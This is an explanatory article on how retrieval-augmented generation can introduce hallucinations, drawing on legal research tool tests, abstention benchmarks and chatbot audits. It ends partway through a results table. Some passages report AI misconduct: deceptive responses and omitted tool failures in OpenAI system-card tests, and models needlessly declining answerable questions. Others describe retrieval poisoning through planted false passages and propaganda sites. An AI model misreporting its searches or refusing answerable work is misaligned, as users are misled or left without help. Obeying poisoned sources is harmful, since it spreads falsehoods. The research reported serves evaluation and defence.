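# Why retrieval-augmented generation can introduce new hallucinations

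## How retrieval-augmented generation works and what counts as a hallucination

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) is a way of answering questions with a language model, the kind of program that runs ChatGPT and similar chatbots. A RAG system searches a collection of documents for text related to the question and gives the results to the model, which uses them to write its answer. Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020) introduced the name in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*. Companies now use RAG when answers must draw on material outside the model's training, such as internal files, medical records or a database of court decisions.

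A language model without documents writes from patterns it learned in training, and some of what it writes is false. These errors are usually called hallucinations. In one well-known case, a New York lawyer faced sanctions for a brief citing court decisions that ChatGPT had invented. Developers turned to retrieval to prevent such errors, and it usually makes them less frequent, but it also introduces new ones. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Attribution Techniques for Mitigating Hallucinated Information in RAG Systems* that a search may return outdated, irrelevant or unverifiable text, which can then mislead the model. The number of such errors an evaluator finds depends on both the system and the evaluator's definition of hallucination.

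### One question through the pipeline

Suppose a user asks what year the US Supreme Court decided *Brown v. Board of Education*, which struck down racial segregation in public schools. The answer is 1954. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2025), a Stanford-led study of commercial legal research tools, uses this question to explain RAG.

A model with no documents gives a closed-book answer, which comes from its training alone. *Brown* is so famous that a capable model will almost certainly get the year right. The training data may contain little or nothing about an obscure case, and the model can then produce a plausible year that may be wrong. Either way, the reader sees only a date and can't tell which kind of answer it is.

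Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) gives a language model passages retrieved from a set of documents to consult when it answers a question. Most of the preparation happens before anyone asks a question. Software first splits every document into chunks, because a whole court opinion, for example, covers too many subjects to match well with a single question. Lewis and colleagues split the December 2018 version of Wikipedia into non-overlapping blocks of 100 words, which produced 21 million chunks. Fixed blocks are a crude way to divide text. Leung, Belbahri and colleagues (2025) built a pipeline based on current industry practice for *Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems*. They recommend splitting at paragraph or section boundaries where the documents have a regular structure, or letting neighbouring chunks overlap a little.

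An embedding model then turns each passage into a vector, a list of several hundred numbers. The model is trained to give similar vectors to texts on similar subjects. The system stores the vectors in an index, and when the question about *Brown* comes in, it turns the question into a vector of the same length.

From here the search is arithmetic. The system multiplies the question's vector and a passage's vector number by number and adds up the products, which gives one similarity score per passage. In the design of Lewis and colleagues, the retriever assigns passage z, for question x, the probability

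p(z | x) ∝ exp(d(z) · q(x))

where d(z) is the passage's vector and q(x) the question's. The exponential makes every score positive and stretches the gaps between them, and dividing by the total makes the results add up to one. If three passages score 3, 2 and 1, for example, their shares come to about 67%, 24% and 9%. The system keeps only the top few passages; Lewis and colleagues used five or ten in training. The score measures resemblance to the question. Whether a passage is true, or still in force, does not enter into it.

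Many current systems add a reranking step, in which another language model compares each surviving passage with the question and reorders the passages. This can be useful even for the *Brown* question, because the Supreme Court issued a second decision under the same name in 1955, on how schools were to carry out the first, and both will closely match the question's wording. A legal database can also look up the case by name and return its recorded date, which is safer for a question this simple.

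Next the system combines the question and the top passages into one prompt, usually with an instruction to answer only from the passages. Text that contains enough information to construct a plausible definite answer is what researchers call sufficient context. The original design handled the passages separately. In its simpler version the model worked out how likely an answer y was given each passage in turn, and the system averaged the results, weighting each by its retrieval share:

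p(y | x) ≈ Σ p(z | x) · p(y | x, z)

Suppose the passages with the three shares above make the answer "1954" 90%, 20% and 50% likely, respectively. The combined probability is 0.67 × 0.9 + 0.24 × 0.2 + 0.09 × 0.5, or about 70%. A misleading passage with a high retrieval share would lower this figure. Systems that put all the passages into a single prompt have no such visible weights. The model internally balances the passages against each other and against its training.

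Finally, the model writes "1954" and the system attaches a citation. In some systems, the model cites sources as it writes. Others may match finished sentences to sources in a second pass. Magesh and colleagues suspect that the tool they tested on Westlaw, the legal database owned by Thomson Reuters, works this way. In both cases the system produces the citation, which can be wrong even when the sentence is right.

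In this sequence, the system searches once and then writes. Mishra, Niroula and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, contrast it with newer "agentic" systems, in which the model decides when to search and what to search for, looks at the results, and repeats the cycle until it has enough information or reaches a limit. Such a system can recover from a poor first search, but an early mistake can also spread through more steps.

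### Why developers expected retrieval to cure hallucination

The argument for RAG was that if a model invents things because its training left it with only an imprecise record of the facts, the remedy is to supply those facts. LLRX's *The Truth About Hallucinations in Legal Research AI* (2023), written for lawyers, attributed the benefit to the model's instructions to keep to the documents it receives. Retrieval also lets developers update the system by replacing documents, without retraining the model, and lets readers check the sources.

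The early results supported this. On Natural Questions, a set of questions that people had typed into Google, the RAG system built by Lewis and colleagues gave exactly the reference answer 44.5% of the time. A closed-book model scored 34.5%, even though it had 11 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) and the model that wrote the RAG system's answers had only 400 million. Human judges also compared 452 pairs of quiz questions, each with one question written using retrieval and one written without it. They found the RAG version more factual in 42.7% of pairs, the other version more factual in 7.1%, and both factual in 17%.

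In the 7.1%, the model did better without documents, so even in the original experiment retrieval sometimes accompanied a worse result. The RAG system also correctly answered 11.8% of the Natural Questions items for which no retrieved passage contained the right answer. Lewis and colleagues counted this as a strength, and for a quiz it is one, but it also means that a model given documents can still draw on what it learned in training. A RAG system's answer therefore may not come from the documents at all.

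Legal publishers promised much more than the research had shown. LexisNexis advertised "hallucination-free linked legal citations" when it launched its research assistant Lexis+ AI in October 2023. Casetext, a start-up that Thomson Reuters bought that year, said its assistant CoCounsel "does not make up facts". In *Introducing AI-Assisted Research*, Thomson Reuters contrasted its Westlaw tool with chatbots that hallucinate and said "We avoid that", but also told users to check the sources. Magesh and colleagues also quote providers who described retrieval as "eliminating" hallucinations, and a Thomson Reuters executive who said in February 2024 that it reduced them "to nearly zero". When they tested three such tools that spring, they found hallucinations in 17% to 33% of the answers, fewer than from GPT-4 without documents.

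LLRX's *Tracking hallucination marketing claims from legal tech vendors*, written in 2026, compared archived web pages with current ones and found that most of the vendors who had overclaimed later backed away, at least implicitly. Ju's *Retrieval-augmented generation in legal tech*, a current Thomson Reuters page, uses the phrase "dramatically reducing hallucination risk". LLRX also warns against quoting the 2024 error rates as if they described today's tools, which it considers much better. That warning about the rates is fair, but the question of what counts as a hallucination still applies, and answering it for legal tools takes some knowledge of how courts use earlier decisions.

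### Courts, precedent and good law

American courts decide cases partly by following precedent, meaning earlier decisions on the same point. Later courts follow the holding, which is the court's answer to the legal question it had to settle. A written opinion also contains the facts, each side's arguments, accounts of older cases, and remarks that were not necessary to the result. A sentence from any of these other parts can read exactly like a statement of law.

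A decision is binding authority for a court that must follow it and persuasive authority for a court that may consider it but is free to disagree. In the federal system, the district courts, which hold trials, sit below thirteen courts of appeals, and the Supreme Court sits above them all. Twelve of the courts of appeals each cover a geographical circuit, and the thirteenth, the Federal Circuit, hears appeals on certain subjects, such as patents, from the whole country. A Ninth Circuit holding binds federal district courts in California, which is in that circuit, but is only persuasive in Texas, which is in the Fifth. When circuits disagree, the same question can have different correct answers in different places until the Supreme Court or Congress settles it. States also have their own courts, and each state's highest court is the final authority on that state's law.

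A holding can also lose its force when a court overrules it, which means declaring in a later case that the earlier rule is no longer the law. For public schools, *Brown* overruled *Plessy v. Ferguson*, the 1896 decision that had allowed "separate but equal" facilities. Legal databases still carry the text of *Plessy*, which doesn't mention the 1954 decision in *Brown*. Lawyers therefore look a case up in a citator, a service that records how later decisions dealt with it, such as LexisNexis's Shepard's or Westlaw's KeyCite. A decision that still stands is "good law". A red flag in KeyCite means that the case is no longer good law on at least one point.

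### Correctness and groundedness

Magesh and colleagues judge an answer by two tests, one of which is correctness. A response is correct if it is true and relevant to the question, and incorrect if it contains any false information. A true answer that covers only part of the question still counts as correct. If the tool declines to answer or replies with something irrelevant, they label the response a refusal.

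The researchers assess groundedness, the link between an answer and its citations, only for correct responses. A response is grounded if its key statements make valid references to relevant legal documents. It is ungrounded if those statements have no citation, and misgrounded if the cited source is misinterpreted or does not apply to the question.

The two tests together give three labels. An accurate response is correct and grounded. A hallucinated response is incorrect or misgrounded. An incomplete response is a refusal or an ungrounded answer. The researchers do not call an ungrounded answer a hallucination, because leaving out a source is not a false claim. Their example is the question of whether the US Constitution protects a right to same-sex marriage, which it does under the Supreme Court's 2015 decision in *Obergefell v. Hodges*.

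| Response | Correctness | Groundedness | Overall label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes, citing *Obergefell v. Hodges* | Correct | Grounded | Accurate |
| Yes, with no citation | Correct | Ungrounded | Incomplete |
| Yes, citing *Miranda v. Arizona* | Correct | Misgrounded | Hallucinated |
| No such right exists | Incorrect | Not assessed | Hallucinated |
| The tool declines to answer | Refusal | Not assessed | Incomplete |

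The *Miranda* response is the contentious one. *Miranda* is a real case, but it deals with the warnings police must give before questioning a suspect and has no bearing on marriage. Magesh and colleagues consider this type of error potentially more dangerous than an invented case because it is harder to spot. The user has to read the source and compare it with the claim. Dahn (2024), the head of Westlaw product management at Thomson Reuters, takes nearly the opposite view in *How Harmful Are Errors in AI Research Results?* Dahn rates the risk from a wrong reference in an otherwise correct answer as low, because a researcher who reads the cited law will notice the error, and the correct answer has already saved time.

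Both positions depend on whether the user reads the source. For a lawyer who always does, Dahn is probably right that a bad footnote does little harm. But a citation is useful to a hurried reader because it suggests that the source would support the claim if checked, and for that reader the *Miranda* response is worse than one with no citation. Magesh and colleagues concede that groundedness may be a matter of degree. For instance, an overruled case can still give a lawyer a useful starting point, but they classify an answer that relies on one as misgrounded.

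### Definitions that give different counts

*A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) traces how the meaning of "hallucination" has broadened since researchers first applied the word to generated text. In machine translation, it meant output unrelated to the source sentence. In summarization, it meant any statement the source did not support, even a true one. As models began to answer questions without a source, it came to mean a false statement about the world. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) keeps both senses, calling a departure from the supplied text a faithfulness hallucination and a conflict with the facts a factuality hallucination.

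An answer can be true and still contradict the passage the model was given. Liu and colleagues imagine a model that receives a passage placing Sherlock Holmes at 221B Baker Street. Asked where Holmes lives, it replies that he is fictional and has no real address. A summarization researcher might call this a hallucination because it contradicts the passage, while a question-answering researcher might not, because it is true. Liu and colleagues propose that every evaluation specify a reference world (what counts as true for the task), what part of that world the model has access to, and a conflict policy (which source takes precedence when sources disagree). An output then counts as a hallucination if at least one claim in it is false under those choices.

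In legal RAG, whether an answer counts as a hallucination depends heavily on the definition of "grounded". In computer science, the word normally means faithful to the supplied documents, whether or not they are accurate or relevant. Magesh and colleagues use it in a legal sense, which requires the answer to rest on the law that actually governs the question. If the search returns a case from the wrong state and the model summarises it perfectly, the answer is grounded in the computer-science sense but misgrounded in the legal one. The computer-science test helps an engineer tell whether the model or the search is at fault, but a user who has to act on the answer needs the legal test because it covers both the search and the writing.

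Vendors have used even narrower definitions. Dahn acknowledges that people often use "hallucination" only for fabrications, but prefers the word "errors" because customers worry at least as much about real cases that are wrong for the question. The LexisNexis promise concerned the links. Replying to the Stanford findings in Legal Dive, the company's product chief explained that "linked" means the user can review the reference through a hyperlink. In *How Lexis+ AI Delivers Hallucination-Free Linked Legal Citations*, Wellen told customers that "our promise is not perfection" but guaranteed the linked citations. A later version of that post, from LexisNexis (2024), calls the citations "verified and reliable" instead.

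Even among the five same-sex-marriage responses, the number of hallucinations depends on the definition. Magesh and colleagues find two, the *Miranda* citation and the flat denial. The Thomson Reuters launch page described hallucinations as plausible responses that are "completely false", which covers only the denial. If a hallucination is an invented case, there are none, since *Obergefell* and *Miranda* both exist. Magesh and colleagues point out that under that definition, a tool that linked to *Brown v. Board of Education* in reply to every query would have only "hallucination-free" citations. If the test is faithfulness to the supplied text, the count depends on what the search returned. Even the denial could pass if the search had returned only an appeals court opinion from before 2015 upholding a state's marriage ban. The two-part test is the better measure for anyone relying on the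 answer, although it takes more work to apply because someone with legal training has to read the sources.

### Where retrieval can add an error

Splitting documents into passages can separate a statement from the words that give it meaning. The search can miss the passage that matters or return one that only resembles it, and reranking can drop a good passage before the model receives it. A document may match the question but not be the one that applies. The model can misread the text, combine passages wrongly, fall back on its training, or answer when the text contains no answer, and the citation step can attach the wrong source. Leung and colleagues sort 16 types of error by the stage that causes them and place half in the stage where the model writes the answer. They leave out faults in the document collection itself, and they warn that an early error often causes later ones.

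## Comparing answers with and without retrieved documents

A wrong answer from a RAG system may come from the retrieved documents, or the model might have given it anyway. To tell which, an evaluator runs the same model on the same questions twice, once without documents (closed-book) and once with them, and compares the answers question by question. Retrieval introduced the error if the model answers wrongly with documents but was right or declined to answer without them.

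### The paired comparison

The evaluator marks each answer as right, wrong or declined, then counts how many questions moved from each closed-book result to each result with documents. This table shows these counts for an invented example of 1,000 questions.

| Closed-book result | Right with documents | Wrong with documents | Declined with documents | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 570 | 30 | 0 | 600 |
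| Wrong | 90 | 50 | 10 | 150 |
| Declined | 150 | 70 | 30 | 250 |
| Total | 810 | 150 | 40 | 1,000 |

With documents, right answers rise from 600 to 810 and wrong answers stay at 150. The model made only 50 of those 150 errors without documents. The other 100 are introduced errors, of which 30 replaced a right answer and 70 replaced an abstention. Because 100 old errors also disappeared, a statistical test for a change in the error rate would find none.

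The flip rate is the share of closed-book correct answers that become wrong with documents, here 30 of 600, or 5%. The repair rate is the share of closed-book wrong answers that become right, here 90 of 150, or 60%. Neither rate includes the 70 errors that replaced abstentions, although there are more than twice as many of these as flips. Published flip rates can also leave out such errors. *Stale-Document Poisoning* (Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger, 2026), for instance, measures the effect of outdated documents only on questions that the model got right unaided. It is safer to publish the whole table, which includes the errors that replaced abstentions.

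On these numbers, a developer should still turn retrieval on, since it gives 210 more right answers and the same number of wrong ones. The errors it introduces are worth studying separately because the developer may be able to trace them to particular passages and prevent them. The totals can also understate the harm these errors do, because a user who would probably look elsewhere after reading "I don't know" may not do so after reading a wrong answer with a citation.

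Some flips from right to wrong are unrelated to the documents. Language models usually pick their words partly at random, so they can answer the same question differently on a second try. Running the closed-book test twice shows how often this happens. If 2% of the right answers turned wrong on the second run, chance could account for about 12 of the 30 flips.

A test for flips also needs questions that the model can answer without search. Braintrust (2026), which sells software for testing AI systems, gave four models 1,329 questions about current events, with and without a web search service. Without search, accuracy ranged from 2.8% for GLM-5.2 to 50.7% for GPT-5.6 Terra. With search, all four models scored between 79.2% and 84.8%. This is strong evidence that search helps with recent events, but it is a poor test for flips, because GLM-5.2 had almost no right answers to lose. *Look It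 Up* (2025), a benchmark for models' built-in web search, includes more suitable questions about fixed facts from before each model's knowledge cut-off, the date at which its training data ends.

Braintrust compared the two runs question by question, but its headline gains are net figures. Claude Sonnet 5's score rose from 24.7% to 79.2%, a gain of 54.5 percentage points. The model could have reached that gain by keeping every answer it already had right, or by losing some of them and getting more new ones right.

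The comparison also needs to count declined answers separately. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* compares two models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The older o4-mini got 24% right, was wrong on 75% and declined 1%, while gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22% right, was wrong on 26% and declined 52%. If a developer adds documents, a misleading passage could turn declined answers into errors, and gpt-5-thinking-mini has far more declined answers than o4-mini.

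A more accurate model has more right answers that retrieved documents can turn wrong. On Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations* page, Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy on a test of knowledge and hallucination, at 79%. At that accuracy, a 5% flip rate over 1,000 questions would produce about 40 flips instead of 30, and there would be fewer errors for the documents to correct.

### Sufficient context

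The paired comparison identifies the answers that changed, and the next step is to find out why. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) examines whether RAG errors arise because the search returns too little or because the model makes poor use of what it gets. The paper defines retrieved text as sufficient context for a question if and only if there is a plausible answer to the question given the information in the text. An answer is plausible if it could be an answer to the question, so a question about a birthplace needs a place.

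Text on the right subject often lacks the information needed to answer the question. *Deeper insights into retrieval augmented generation* (Rashtchian and Juan, 2025) gives an example about the web's "Page Not Found" error, code 404. The question is which famous laboratory contained the room 404 that gave the error its name. A passage explaining what the error means and why it occurs is highly relevant, but it is insufficient unless it names CERN, the European physics laboratory. Text can also be insufficient because it is ambiguous. For example, "Ali lives in Paris" does not establish which country Ali lives in, because there is also a Paris in Texas.

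A passage can count as sufficient context even if it is false. For example, the passage that tells the story about room 404 counts as sufficient, although Robert Cailliau, who helped develop the web at CERN, has called the story a myth. Joren and colleagues allowed for this deliberately because they wanted a label that a working system could assign before answering, when it has no reference answer to check against.

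The researchers needed an automatic rater to label thousands of cases. They had people judge 115 question-context pairs, many chosen to be difficult, and compared several methods with those judgments. Gemini 1.5 Pro, given instructions and one worked example, matched the human judgments on 93% of the pairs. Checking whether the text contained the reference answer matched them on 81%, but this method requires having that answer already.

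The researchers then applied the rater to three sets of questions. FreshQA supplied 452 questions on time-sensitive facts, along with hand-picked web pages that should support the answers. HotpotQA and Musique supplied 500 questions each, many of which require combining facts from several passages. The rater judged the context sufficient for 77% of the FreshQA questions, but only about 45% of the Musique questions and 44% of the HotpotQA questions. The model therefore usually had to answer questions from those two sets using incomplete material.

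The clearest results come from the 115 hand-labelled pairs, because they don't depend on an automatic rater to classify the context as sufficient or insufficient. The context was sufficient in 63 pairs and insufficient in 52.

| Model | Context | Right | Declined | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Sufficient | 85.7% | 11.1% | 3.2% |
| GPT-4o | Sufficient | 82.5% | 4.8% | 12.7% |
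| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Sufficient | 84.1% | 1.6% | 14.3% |
| Gemma 2 27B | Sufficient | 71.4% | 3.2% | 25.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Insufficient | 9.6% | 53.8% | 36.5% |
| GPT-4o | Insufficient | 23.1% | 61.5% | 15.4% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Insufficient | 9.6% | 50.0% | 40.4% |
| Gemma 2 27B | Insufficient | 9.6% | 55.8% | 34.6% |

These groups are small, so a difference of a few points between models means little. But every model gave some wrong answers even when the text contained the information needed, so better search alone would not remove all the errors. Joren and colleagues found that in some similar cases from the larger datasets, the model failed to combine facts or do the arithmetic. In other cases, the source contradicted the reference answer, and the model may have repeated the source.

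Models were also often right when the context was insufficient. On the three larger datasets, the stronger models answered correctly 35% to 62% of the time in such cases. The researchers think that knowledge from training explains most of these answers. A model can also guess the answer to a yes-or-no question, or use a passage that supplies one missing fact. For example, a model may have to say who first voiced the main character of the series that includes the game *Mickey's Safari in Letterland*. The passage may describe the title as a video game and mention that Walt Disney voiced Mickey Mouse in cartoons, but the model has to infer that the game belongs to the Mickey Mouse series. A system that declined whenever the context was insufficient would give none of these correct answers.

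### The fall in abstention

The models in this study declined to answer less often when they were given documents. Claude 3.5 Sonnet went from declining 84.1% of questions to 52%, Gemini 1.5 Pro from 100% to 18.6%, and GPT-4o from 34.4% to 31.2%. Much of this drop may be the intended effect of retrieval, since a model that lacked the answer now has it. But Joren and colleagues also found that models answered wrongly when they should have declined, and suggest that having any context at all may make a model more confident.

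These percentages are often quoted, but the paper does not name the dataset behind them. A caption gives the same 100% for Gemini on FreshQA, but the other figures cannot all be for the full FreshQA set. The paper's accuracy table shows that Claude answered about 64% of FreshQA questions correctly with documents, so it could not also have declined to answer 52%. The direction of the change is probably right, but its size is uncertain.

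Rashtchian and Juan also report that Gemma was wrong on 10.2% of questions with no context and on 66.1% with insufficient context. This is not a paired comparison either, because the 10.2% appears to cover every question in the set, while the 66.1% covers only those for which the supplied text was insufficient, and these may well be harder.

For Mistral 7B, a small open model, the paper reports right answers, wrong answers and abstentions on the same questions. On Musique, documents raised right answers from 6.6% to 28.8% and cut abstentions from 29.8% to 11.8%, but wrong answers fell only from 63.6% to 59.4%. On HotpotQA, wrong answers fell from 60.4% to 44.2%, while abstentions rose slightly, from 7.6% to 9.2%, so documents do not always reduce abstention. These figures are also totals, so they do not show how many of the remaining errors were new.

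### Declining on a combined score

As a remedy, Joren and colleagues propose selective answering, which lets the system withhold an answer that looks likely to be wrong. It uses two signals. The first is the model's confidence in its own answer. For open models, the researchers sampled 20 answers to each question and had the model judge repeatedly whether they were correct. For commercial models, where so many calls would cost too much, they asked for the two most likely answers and a probability for each. The second signal is a yes-or-no label for whether the context is sufficient, which comes from FLAMe, a smaller and cheaper rater than Gemini.

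A logistic regression, a standard formula for predicting a yes-or-no outcome, combines the two signals:

p(wrong) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a + b · confidence + c · sufficiency)))

Sufficiency is 1 or 0, and the researchers fit the weights a, b and c to answers they have already marked. The system declines to answer if the predicted risk is above a limit the developer sets. A stricter limit produces fewer answers (lower coverage), but a larger share of them should be right (higher selective accuracy). In the invented example, the system with documents answered 960 of 1,000 questions (96% coverage) and got 810 of those right (about 84% selective accuracy). A medical service might accept much lower coverage to raise selective accuracy.

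Compared with confidence alone, the combined score gave a 2% to 10% increase in the share of answers that were correct. The largest gains, of more than 10%, came from Gemma on HotpotQA at the strictest settings. Gemma showed no gain on Musique because the fitted weight on sufficiency was zero. The gain is useful but modest, and the sufficiency label cannot detect when a passage clearly supports a false answer.

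The researchers also tried to train Mistral 7B to decline questions by replacing 20% of the answers in its training examples with "I don't know". On Musique, the retrained models declined only 1% to 2% of questions and were wrong on about 75%, a higher error rate than the untrained model had with the same documents.

### Newer tests of abstention

The models in *Sufficient Context* date from 2024, and a test of newer models suggests the opposite. *DeclineCraft* (Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro, 2026) uses 1,000 questions drawn from the wiki for the video game Minecraft, with search limited to the wiki's pages as they stood on March 31, 2025. Those pages answer 700 of the questions. The other 300 concern features that the wiki documented later, such as copper horse armor, so the correct response is that the information is missing. An invented armor value counts as a failure, and so does a claim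 that the item does not exist.

Across 27 models, some tested in two modes, the average rate of correct abstention on the 300 questions rose from 17.1% without documents to 56.4% after a single search. Accuracy on the answerable questions rose from 24.3% to 68.5%. Most models attempted more of the answerable questions and declined more of the unanswerable ones.

The two studies conflict less than they appear to from their headline figures. All the questions in the three main datasets of Joren and colleagues have answers, so a model may abstain less there because it found them. The 300 Minecraft questions have no answer in the material, and the closed-book models rarely declined them, so there was much more room to improve. For the copper armor question, the retrieved pages listed leather, iron, gold and diamond armor, and one model used that list to explain what was missing. Documents can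 therefore help a model recognise that an answer is missing. Even so, after one search the models failed to report this on more than 40% of the unanswerable questions.

When Thakur and colleagues let the models request up to two more rounds of retrieval, correct abstention fell further, to 46.4%, while accuracy on the answerable questions barely changed, from 68.5% to 69.3%. In one case, GPT-OSS 120B correctly declined a question about a creature called the Sulfur Cube, but after more searching it found a passage about Magma Cubes and answered from that. The experiment can't separate the effect of repeated searching from that of having more text, but either would be a concern for agentic systems. *Unlocking dependable responses with Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform's Agentic RAG* (Rashtchian and Juan, 2026) describes a Google product that keeps searching for sufficient context before it answers.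 Buyers of such a system should test it on questions that its documents cannot answer.

Telling a model to abstain when it lacks evidence works well, but the instruction works badly when the evidence is false. In *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context*, Setiawan (2026) gave three small models the same questions with different sets of passages and told them to abstain if the text did not contain enough information. With the supporting passages removed, the models answered at most 3% of the questions. Setiawan then edited one passage to support a wrong answer, for example by replacing the singer Tami Lynn's name with "Anne Archer". The models answered between 13.6% and 74.3% of these questions, depending on the model and question set, and 63% of those answers repeated the planted name or fact. The models had arguably followed the instruction, because the edited passage contained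 enough information to answer.

Setiawan also used the paired comparison as a live check. The system answers once with documents and once without, and declines to respond if the answers differ and the model is confident in the one it gave without documents. This cut the share of misleading questions answered from 41.6% to 13.3%, but it also discarded many correct answers. That loss is hard to avoid because a document that corrects a model's mistake produces the same disagreement as one that introduces a mistake.

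Declining answerable questions is also a failure. Thakur and colleagues tested a small model that its developers had trained to abstain. It correctly declined 89.3% of the unanswerable questions, compared with 35.7% for its base model, but attempted only 43.6% of the answerable ones. *LIT-RAGBench* (2026) found that ordinary models also abstain unnecessarily. Qwen3-235B, a large open model, declined 12% of the questions it had enough information to answer.

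### Chatbots with web search

Most people encounter retrieval as the web search built into a chatbot. NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources, regularly tests whether leading chatbots repeat false claims in the news. Its *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) reports that from August 2024 to August 2025, the share of prompts that got no real answer fell from 31% to 0%, while the share that got a false claim rose from 18% to 35%. NewsGuard blames the spread of live web search, which led chatbots to use unreliable sites, including some that propagandists had set up for chatbots to find.

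The remaining responses, in which the chatbot debunked the claim, must have risen from 51% to 65%. So the former non-answers appear to have split between false answers and correct ones, much as the 250 abstentions did in the invented example. But this is not a paired test, because the chatbots changed in many ways during the year, and so did the news. The monthly figures also vary widely. NewsGuard's *July 2025 — AI False Claim Monitor* (2025) reported false claims in 20% of responses, one month before the 35%. The August audit used just 10 false claims, each in a neutral, a leading and a malicious wording (Euronews, 2025). The results therefore depend heavily on which claims NewsGuard picks, and they do not estimate how often chatbots are wrong in ordinary use.

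OpenAI ran a more controlled comparison for its GPT-5 system card, the safety report that accompanied the model in 2025, using the same prompts with browsing on and off. The prompts came from LongFact, which asks for detailed answers about concepts or particular objects, such as people and places, and FActScore, which asks for biographies. o3, itself one of the models under test, listed the factual claims in each answer and checked them on the web. The table shows the share of false claims OpenAI reported without and with browsing.

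| Model | Browsing | LongFact, concepts | LongFact, objects | FActScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking | Off | 1.1% | 1.4% | 3.7% |
| gpt-5-thinking | On | 0.7% | 0.8% | 1.0% |
| o3 | Off | 5.9% | 7.9% | 24.2% |
| o3 | On | 4.5% | 5.1% | 5.7% |
| o4-mini | Off | 2.3% | 9.6% | 37.7% |
| o4-mini | On | 3.1% | 4.1% | 5.1% |

Browsing lowered the error rate in eight of the nine comparisons, most of all for biographies, where the models made the most mistakes from memory. The exception was o4-mini on concepts, where the error rate rose from 2.3% to 3.1%. This may be chance, or the web pages may have misled the model on subjects it already handled well. We can't tell which from the published rates, because they are totals. Cross-tabulating the results would be harder here than for short questions, because a long answer written with browsing may contain different claims from one written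 without it.

Later system cards give less information about this comparison. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), which covers GPT-5.2, tests prompts that resemble real ChatGPT conversations. The blog post *GPT‑5.2* (2025), citing a Mashable report, gives average hallucination rates of 10.9% for GPT-5.2 Thinking and 12.7% for its predecessor, with a lower rate for GPT-5.2 when it could browse. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) measures factual errors only on conversations that users had flagged as containing them. It does not separate results with browsing from those without, so finding out how often search introduces errors into the newer model's answers would require a new paired test.

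OpenAI still tests what happens when search fails completely. The GPT-5 card includes browsing tasks with deliberately broken tools, on which o3 gave deceptive responses 61% of the time and gpt-5-thinking 11%. The GPT-6 Astra card measures how often a response omits that the search tool was unavailable. At the highest reasoning setting, this omission was about ten times as common with the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol as with Astra. When it happens, the user gets a closed-book answer but may believe that the model looked it up.

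## Testing legal research tools by question type

Legal publishers sell their research tools as finished products, so outside testers usually see only the answers that the tools give with retrieved documents. The best-known test, by Magesh and colleagues, therefore compares three commercial tools with a separate model, GPT-4, answering without documents, rather than comparing each tool with and without retrieval. Its strength is that people with legal training graded every answer by hand and sorted the questions into types, so readers can see which types produce the most errors.

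### The questions and the grading

The researchers publicly preregistered 202 questions on March 22, 2024, before the test, so they could not choose questions afterwards to make a tool look better or worse.

| Type | Questions | What the questions ask |
|---|---|---|
| General legal research | 80 | Practice questions for the bar exam, the lawyers' licensing test (20); well-established rules, such as the four factors of fair use (20); how one Supreme Court decision treated another (20); definitions of legal doctrines (10); the same definitions after a passage of irrelevant text (10) |
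| Jurisdiction- or time-specific | 70 | Issues the Supreme Court decided between 2000 and 2019 (30); the rule in one circuit where circuits disagree (19); recent changes in the law (11); local rules of particular federal district courts (10) |
| False premise | 22 | Requests for a case holding the opposite of what a real case held (10); requests for a case supporting an absurd proposition (10); the career of a fictional judge (2) |
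| Factual recall | 30 | The author, year or formal citation of a randomly chosen case (10 each) |

Two of the tools, LexisNexis's Lexis+ AI and Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research, search large databases of cases and statutes. The third, Thomson Reuters's Ask Practical Law AI, searches only guides and articles written by the company's editors. The team ran Lexis+ AI, Ask Practical Law AI and GPT-4 between March 22 and April 22, 2024, and the Westlaw tool from May 23 to 27.

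GPT-4 was instructed to cite cases and not to hedge "unless absolutely necessary". This made its answers easier to compare with those of the legal tools, but also discouraged it from declining to answer. A more cautious prompt might have produced fewer closed-book errors and more refusals.

Graders counted a false statement against an answer even if it did not matter to the question, and they marked a formal citation incorrect if it had the wrong year or omitted the court. On false-premise questions, they accepted a reply saying that no supporting case could be found, but counted a stock refusal as a refusal.

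Three people divided the grading between them. A fourth, working only from the written instructions, regraded a sample of 48 answers and gave the same overall label to 41 of them, or 85.4%. Some of that agreement would occur by luck, and a statistic called Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The graders' agreement score was 0.77, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. That is good for a task this complex, but the graders still disagreed on about one answer in seven, so a difference of a few percentage points between tools means little.

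### Results for each tool

The study's appendix lists the number of hallucinated and incomplete answers for each question type. The percentages below come from those counts, and some differ by about one percentage point from the figures in the article's text.

| System | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% |
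| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 63% | 17% |
| GPT-4, closed-book | 49% | 8% | 43% |

All three tools hallucinated less often than GPT-4, but only Lexis+ AI was also accurate more often. Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI hallucinated at the same rate, but for very different reasons. Ask Practical Law AI often avoided false claims by making no claim, giving incomplete answers to 128 of the 202 questions.

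Leaving out incomplete answers changes the ranking. Lexis+ AI hallucinated in 21% of its complete answers, Westlaw in 44%, Ask Practical Law AI in 46% and GPT-4 in 47%. A lawyer therefore had little more reason to trust a complete answer from either of the two Thomson Reuters products, Westlaw and Ask Practical Law AI, than one from GPT-4. Most of their apparent advantage over GPT-4 came from giving fewer complete answers.

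### Results by question type

The next table gives the share of answers that were hallucinated for each type.

| Type | Questions | Lexis+ AI | Westlaw | Practical Law | GPT-4 |
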